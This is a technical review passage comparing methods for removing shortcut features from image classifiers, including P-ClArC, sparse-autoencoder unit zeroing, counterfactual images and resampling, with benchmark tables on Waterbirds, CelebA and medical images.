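If a spurious feature corresponds to one direction in an encoder's representation, a developer can remove that direction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the paper that adapted SpRAy to larger collections, introduced a method called P-ClArC. The developer labels some images of one class by whether they contain the feature and subtracts the mean representation of those without it from the mean of those with it. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction v. A new layer then replaces each representation z with

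$$z' = z - v\,v^{\top}(z - z_0)$$

where z₀ is the mean for images without the feature. Along v, every image now has the same value, so later layers can't use it to tell images apart.

This also removes any part of the core feature that lies along v. If the bird's vector is (1, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.8), removing v shortens the bird's vector to 0.8 of its length. A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the representation in place and fine-tunes the model with an extra loss that is high when a small movement along v changes the model's answer.

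In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) first train a small network to separate the features by converting the representation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any one image. They set the 1 per cent of these numbers most strongly correlated with the spurious feature to zero, then convert the list back and pass it to the original classifier, which is unchanged.

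They compared this with two of the methods above on Waterbirds and on ISIC skin images in which half the benign lesions and 0.5 per cent of the malignant ones had coloured patches beside them. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 with different numbers of labelled images per group.

| Method | Waterbirds, 25 | Waterbirds, 200 | Skin lesions, 25 | Skin lesions, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
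| None | 67.9% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Discarding until groups are equal | 59.0% | 76.2% | 27.7% | 58.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 78.4% | 83.4% | 20.6% | 73.0% |
| Setting shortcut units to zero | 83.3% | 83.6% | 74.9% | 74.8% |

Finding and zeroing the shortcut's units works with 25 labelled images per group, whereas retraining on so few can make a model worse. One reason may be that zeroing uses the labels only to identify the units, while the other two methods learn a classifier from them. The advantage depends on the network. With AlexNet, an older design, discarding images did better than zeroing units on Waterbirds at every number of labels. Ahsan and colleagues also had a balanced validation set with 200 labelled images per group, which few teams with so little labelled data would have.

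### Adding counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a minimally changed copy of a picture that makes the model give a different answer. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses such images to fill the missing groups:

1. Train an image generator on the same training set.
2. Use it to alter each picture as little as possible until the model's answer flips.
3. Ask a teacher, normally a human expert, whether the thing itself has changed.
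4. If it hasn't, add the altered picture to the training set with its original label.
5. Fine-tune the model on the enlarged set.

If the generator turns the lake behind a duck into grass and the model now predicts "landbird", the teacher still labels the bird a duck. The altered picture becomes a new example of a waterbird on land. The method needs no group labels, and it can work even when the training set contains no exceptions to the shortcut. The balancing methods and Group DRO can't work on such a set, because they need examples from every group.

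### Results on Waterbirds and hair colour

Most of these methods made their reputation on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Li and colleagues collected these results, using the better of the published figure and their own for each competing method:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
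|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.3% | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 93.3% | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 93.5% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | Validation | 94.2% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| CHORD | None | 95.5% | 93.1% | 89.1% |

All the corrections raised worst-group accuracy a lot and lowered average accuracy by 2 to 4 points on Waterbirds. Average accuracy is expected to fall when a model stops using a cue that is usually right. The top three methods performed too similarly to rank.

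CHORD's result on Waterbirds is less impressive than it looks, because CHORD finds its outliers and retrains its classifier on the validation images, half of which contradict the shortcut. Retraining on these images would weaken the shortcut even without a method for finding exceptions. CelebA is a fairer test because its validation set keeps the natural mix of hair colour and sex. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, Group DRO with its group labels reached 74.5 per cent on the worst group, compared with 71.4 for CHORD and 31.2 for ordinary training.

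### Scarce data and strong confounding

In April 2026, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender of the Technical University of Berlin published a much harder comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Earlier tests usually had hundreds of exceptions, while a medical team may have a handful. Delzer and Bender used five image collections:

| Task | Spurious feature |
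|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Is a person smiling? | How solid an added watermark is |
| Is a person blond? | Sex |
| Does tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour of the stain, which differs between two hospitals |
| Has an ovarian follicle begun to grow? | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four sets, they made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, 98 per cent of each class followed the shortcut. In the other, only one class was tied to the spurious feature. Each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They used the follicle set as it was, with 1,507 images and a natural link between size and label.

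They trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on each of the nine sets and applied every correction to that network. Several of the networks relied almost entirely on the shortcut, with under 10 per cent accuracy on the worst group. They gave the methods that require group labels either the true labels or labels derived from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine sets. The table shows averages calculated from their results, where "group average" is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

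| Method | Group average, nine sets | Worst group, nine sets | Group average, five sets, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Retraining the last layer | 68.8% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Removing a direction (P-ClArC) | 75.2% | 47.9% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Penalising a direction (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
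| Counterfactual images | 84.1% | 63.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% (no labels needed) |

Retraining the last layer did worst, although it was among the best methods on Waterbirds. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the layer on images the network had already been trained on, 8 per group. In most cases the network had memorised all 32, so the errors were almost zero and the last layer barely changed. The follicle set had 93 images per group, and the network at first got only 82 per cent of them right. Retraining there raised the group average from 72.5 to 82.7 per cent, second only to counterfactual images. The method's low average is therefore due more to the lack of fresh exceptions than to the method itself. Group DRO may have been limited in the same way, because Delzer and Bender applied it to already trained networks rather than using it from the start.

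Counterfactual images had the highest group average on six of the nine sets. They were also the only correction that helped much when the spurious feature was sex, which involves many small differences in a face and is hard to capture as one direction. But on one version of the tissue set, they left the group average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause, partly because only an expert can tell whether an altered slide looks right.

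The comparison's design also favoured counterfactual images, because it replaced the human teacher with a network trained on a balanced version of the same data. A team with balanced data could train on it directly and would not need a correction. The network is a reasonable stand-in for a person judging smiles, but a pathologist may be less reliable on altered images of tissue. Both authors had also worked on the method before. An independent test with human teachers would show how much of the method's lead remains.

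SpRAy's labels were a weak point for the other methods. They were almost perfect for the squares, but of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy marked as having a solid watermark, only 6 had one. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers outlined clusters by hand, already knowing which feature they were looking for. For some of the tissue images, SpRAy instead picked out black bars that happened to appear in only one class.

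### Choosing a model with two validation images

Most corrections have settings, such as which layer to alter and how strongly. Developers try many combinations and keep the one that does best on the validation set. Delzer and Bender kept the one with the highest average accuracy across groups, but with two images in a minority group, that group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

If a correction works badly and leaves a model right on only 30 per cent of a minority group, the model still has a 9 per cent chance of classifying both of the group's validation images correctly. P-ClArC has 52 possible combinations of 13 layers, 2 classes from which to estimate the direction and 2 ways to estimate it. If all of them were this bad and their results were independent, about five would look perfect on the minority group. A good model that is right on 80 per cent of the group would miss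 at least one of the two images 36 per cent of the time.

The experiments showed the same problem. For one version of the blond-hair set, validation scores were highest when the direction was removed after the first layer, but test scores were highest when it was removed after the sixth. On the follicles, the P-ClArC model chosen by validation scored 76.6 per cent on the test, while one that differed only in how it estimated the direction scored 81.1. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, choosing an RR-ClArC model by its validation score was no better than choosing one at random.

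Group DRO and last-layer retraining were affected less because they have few settings to choose. RR-ClArC has many settings and is sensitive to them. For one version of the squares, RR-ClArC's score rose from 79.6 to 86.8 per cent when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones, although the two sets were nearly identical. Chance alone can therefore move a result by about 7 points, which is more than many of the differences in the table.

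### A benchmark on medical images

Simple balancing did much better in a February 2026 benchmark with larger training sets. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared resampling with methods that separate the core and spurious features inside the network. These methods split the representation into a part z₁, which predicts the disease, and a part z₂, which predicts the spurious feature. They then minimise

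$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. Another is mutual information, which a second network has to estimate. The benchmark also included adversarial training, in which the encoder learns to make the spurious feature unreadable.

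In the training sets, 95 per cent of images followed the shortcut, while in the "reversed" tests 95 per cent contradicted it. The table gives the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, where the shortcut was the patient's sex, and for detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, where it was an artificial filter.

| Method | X-rays, original test | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, reversed | Training time, X-rays |
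|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 min |
| Resampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and resampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 min |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining resampling with separation works best. On the X-rays, however, resampling alone accounts for nearly all of the gain. Its score of 0.84 can't be distinguished from the combination's 0.85, because results varied by 0.04 or 0.05 between training runs. The combination has a clearer advantage on the eye scans. It also left less information about the spurious feature, the patient's sex, in z₁. A simple classifier could still read sex from z₁ with 67 per cent accuracy after resampling alone, compared with 54 per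 cent after the combination.

Resampling worked here because the training sets contained enough exceptions to resample. The sets came from collections of about 40,000 to 100,000 images, so even when exceptions made up only 5 per cent of a set, there were far more than 8 per group.

### When ordinary training does as well

In several large benchmarks, ordinary training matched or beat the special methods. In the best known, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) tuned every method with the same care and found that none clearly beat ordinary training. Part of a new method's apparent gain can come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline. On Waterbirds, for example, ordinary training of the same network design reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent in the original study and 72.6 per cent in the comparison above.

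The objection is strongest when the link between shortcut and label is moderate or the shift is unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether models work on new kinds of image, such as sketches after training on photographs, where there may be no single strong shortcut to remove. Müller and Berens also found support for the objection when they varied the strength of the link. On handwritten digits, where the shortcut was the thickness of the writing, corrections brought almost no gain until more than 85 per cent of the images followed it. On the eye scans, gains began at around 90 per cent, although on the X-rays several methods already helped at 70 to 85 per cent.

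The evidence supports correcting for a shortcut that is both known and strong. The rise from 0.46 to 0.84 on the reversed X-rays is too large for tuning to plausibly explain. A developer should therefore measure worst-group accuracy first, and correct only if it is low.

### Strengthening another shortcut

Correcting one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using pictures of cars with two spurious features, the background and a second object beside the car. Methods that reduced reliance on one tended to increase reliance on the other.

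The two-input model suggests one reason. Suppose the bird is replaced with a second shortcut, an object that agrees with the label in 95 per cent of pictures, as the background does. After ten training steps, each shortcut has a weight of 1.44. If a developer first balances the background, its weight stays at zero and the object's weight reaches 1.97 in the same ten steps. With only one cue, the model makes larger errors for longer, and these errors keep increasing the object's weight. With unlimited training, that weight would approach 2.94 in both cases, so in this example balancing speeds up the growth of the second shortcut's weight but doesn't change its limit.

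However, correcting one shortcut sometimes weakens others. Removing JPEG traces from an encoder also reduced its sensitivity to resizing and camera type, perhaps because all three depend on fine pixel detail. A background and an object don't share a basis like this. The finding matters most in hospitals, where markers, image borders and patient position may all indicate the same source. Group labels for one of them don't protect against the others, so a developer needs to test the corrected model for every known shortcut, including those that seemed harmless before.

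### The cost of collecting exceptions

People's time is usually a bigger constraint than computing time. In Delzer and Bender's study, removing a direction took a minute or two, and even the longest Group DRO runs took less than two hours. But for Group DRO on Waterbirds, someone must label the background of all 4,795 training images. For the counterfactual method, the generator made four altered versions of each picture, so for a set of 1,000 pictures, a human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 altered versions. At five seconds each, that would take an expert about five and a half hours, not counting the time to train the generator.

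The effort needed to collect the missing examples depends on how the team looks for them. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the Waterbirds training images. At that rate, a team photographing birds at random would need about 17,000 pictures to get 200 of them. A team that looked specifically for ducks on grass could find 200 much sooner, and a hospital that records chest drains could search its archive for cases of collapsed lung without a drain.

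Whichever method a team chooses, it needs some of these exceptions to tell whether the correction worked. If a model is right on 80 per cent of a minority group, the team can measure this to within about 16 percentage points with 25 test images, and to within about 8 with 100. A team that has found 100 images for testing can probably find more for training in the same way. On the skin lesions, retraining the last layer on 200 fresh images per group raised worst-group accuracy from 33.5 to 73.0 per cent.

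Sometimes the team can't find the exceptions, for example when only one hospital treats a rare disease. The only options may then be to suppress the hospital's traces or generate altered scans, but the team would have no real scans from other hospitals to check the result against.
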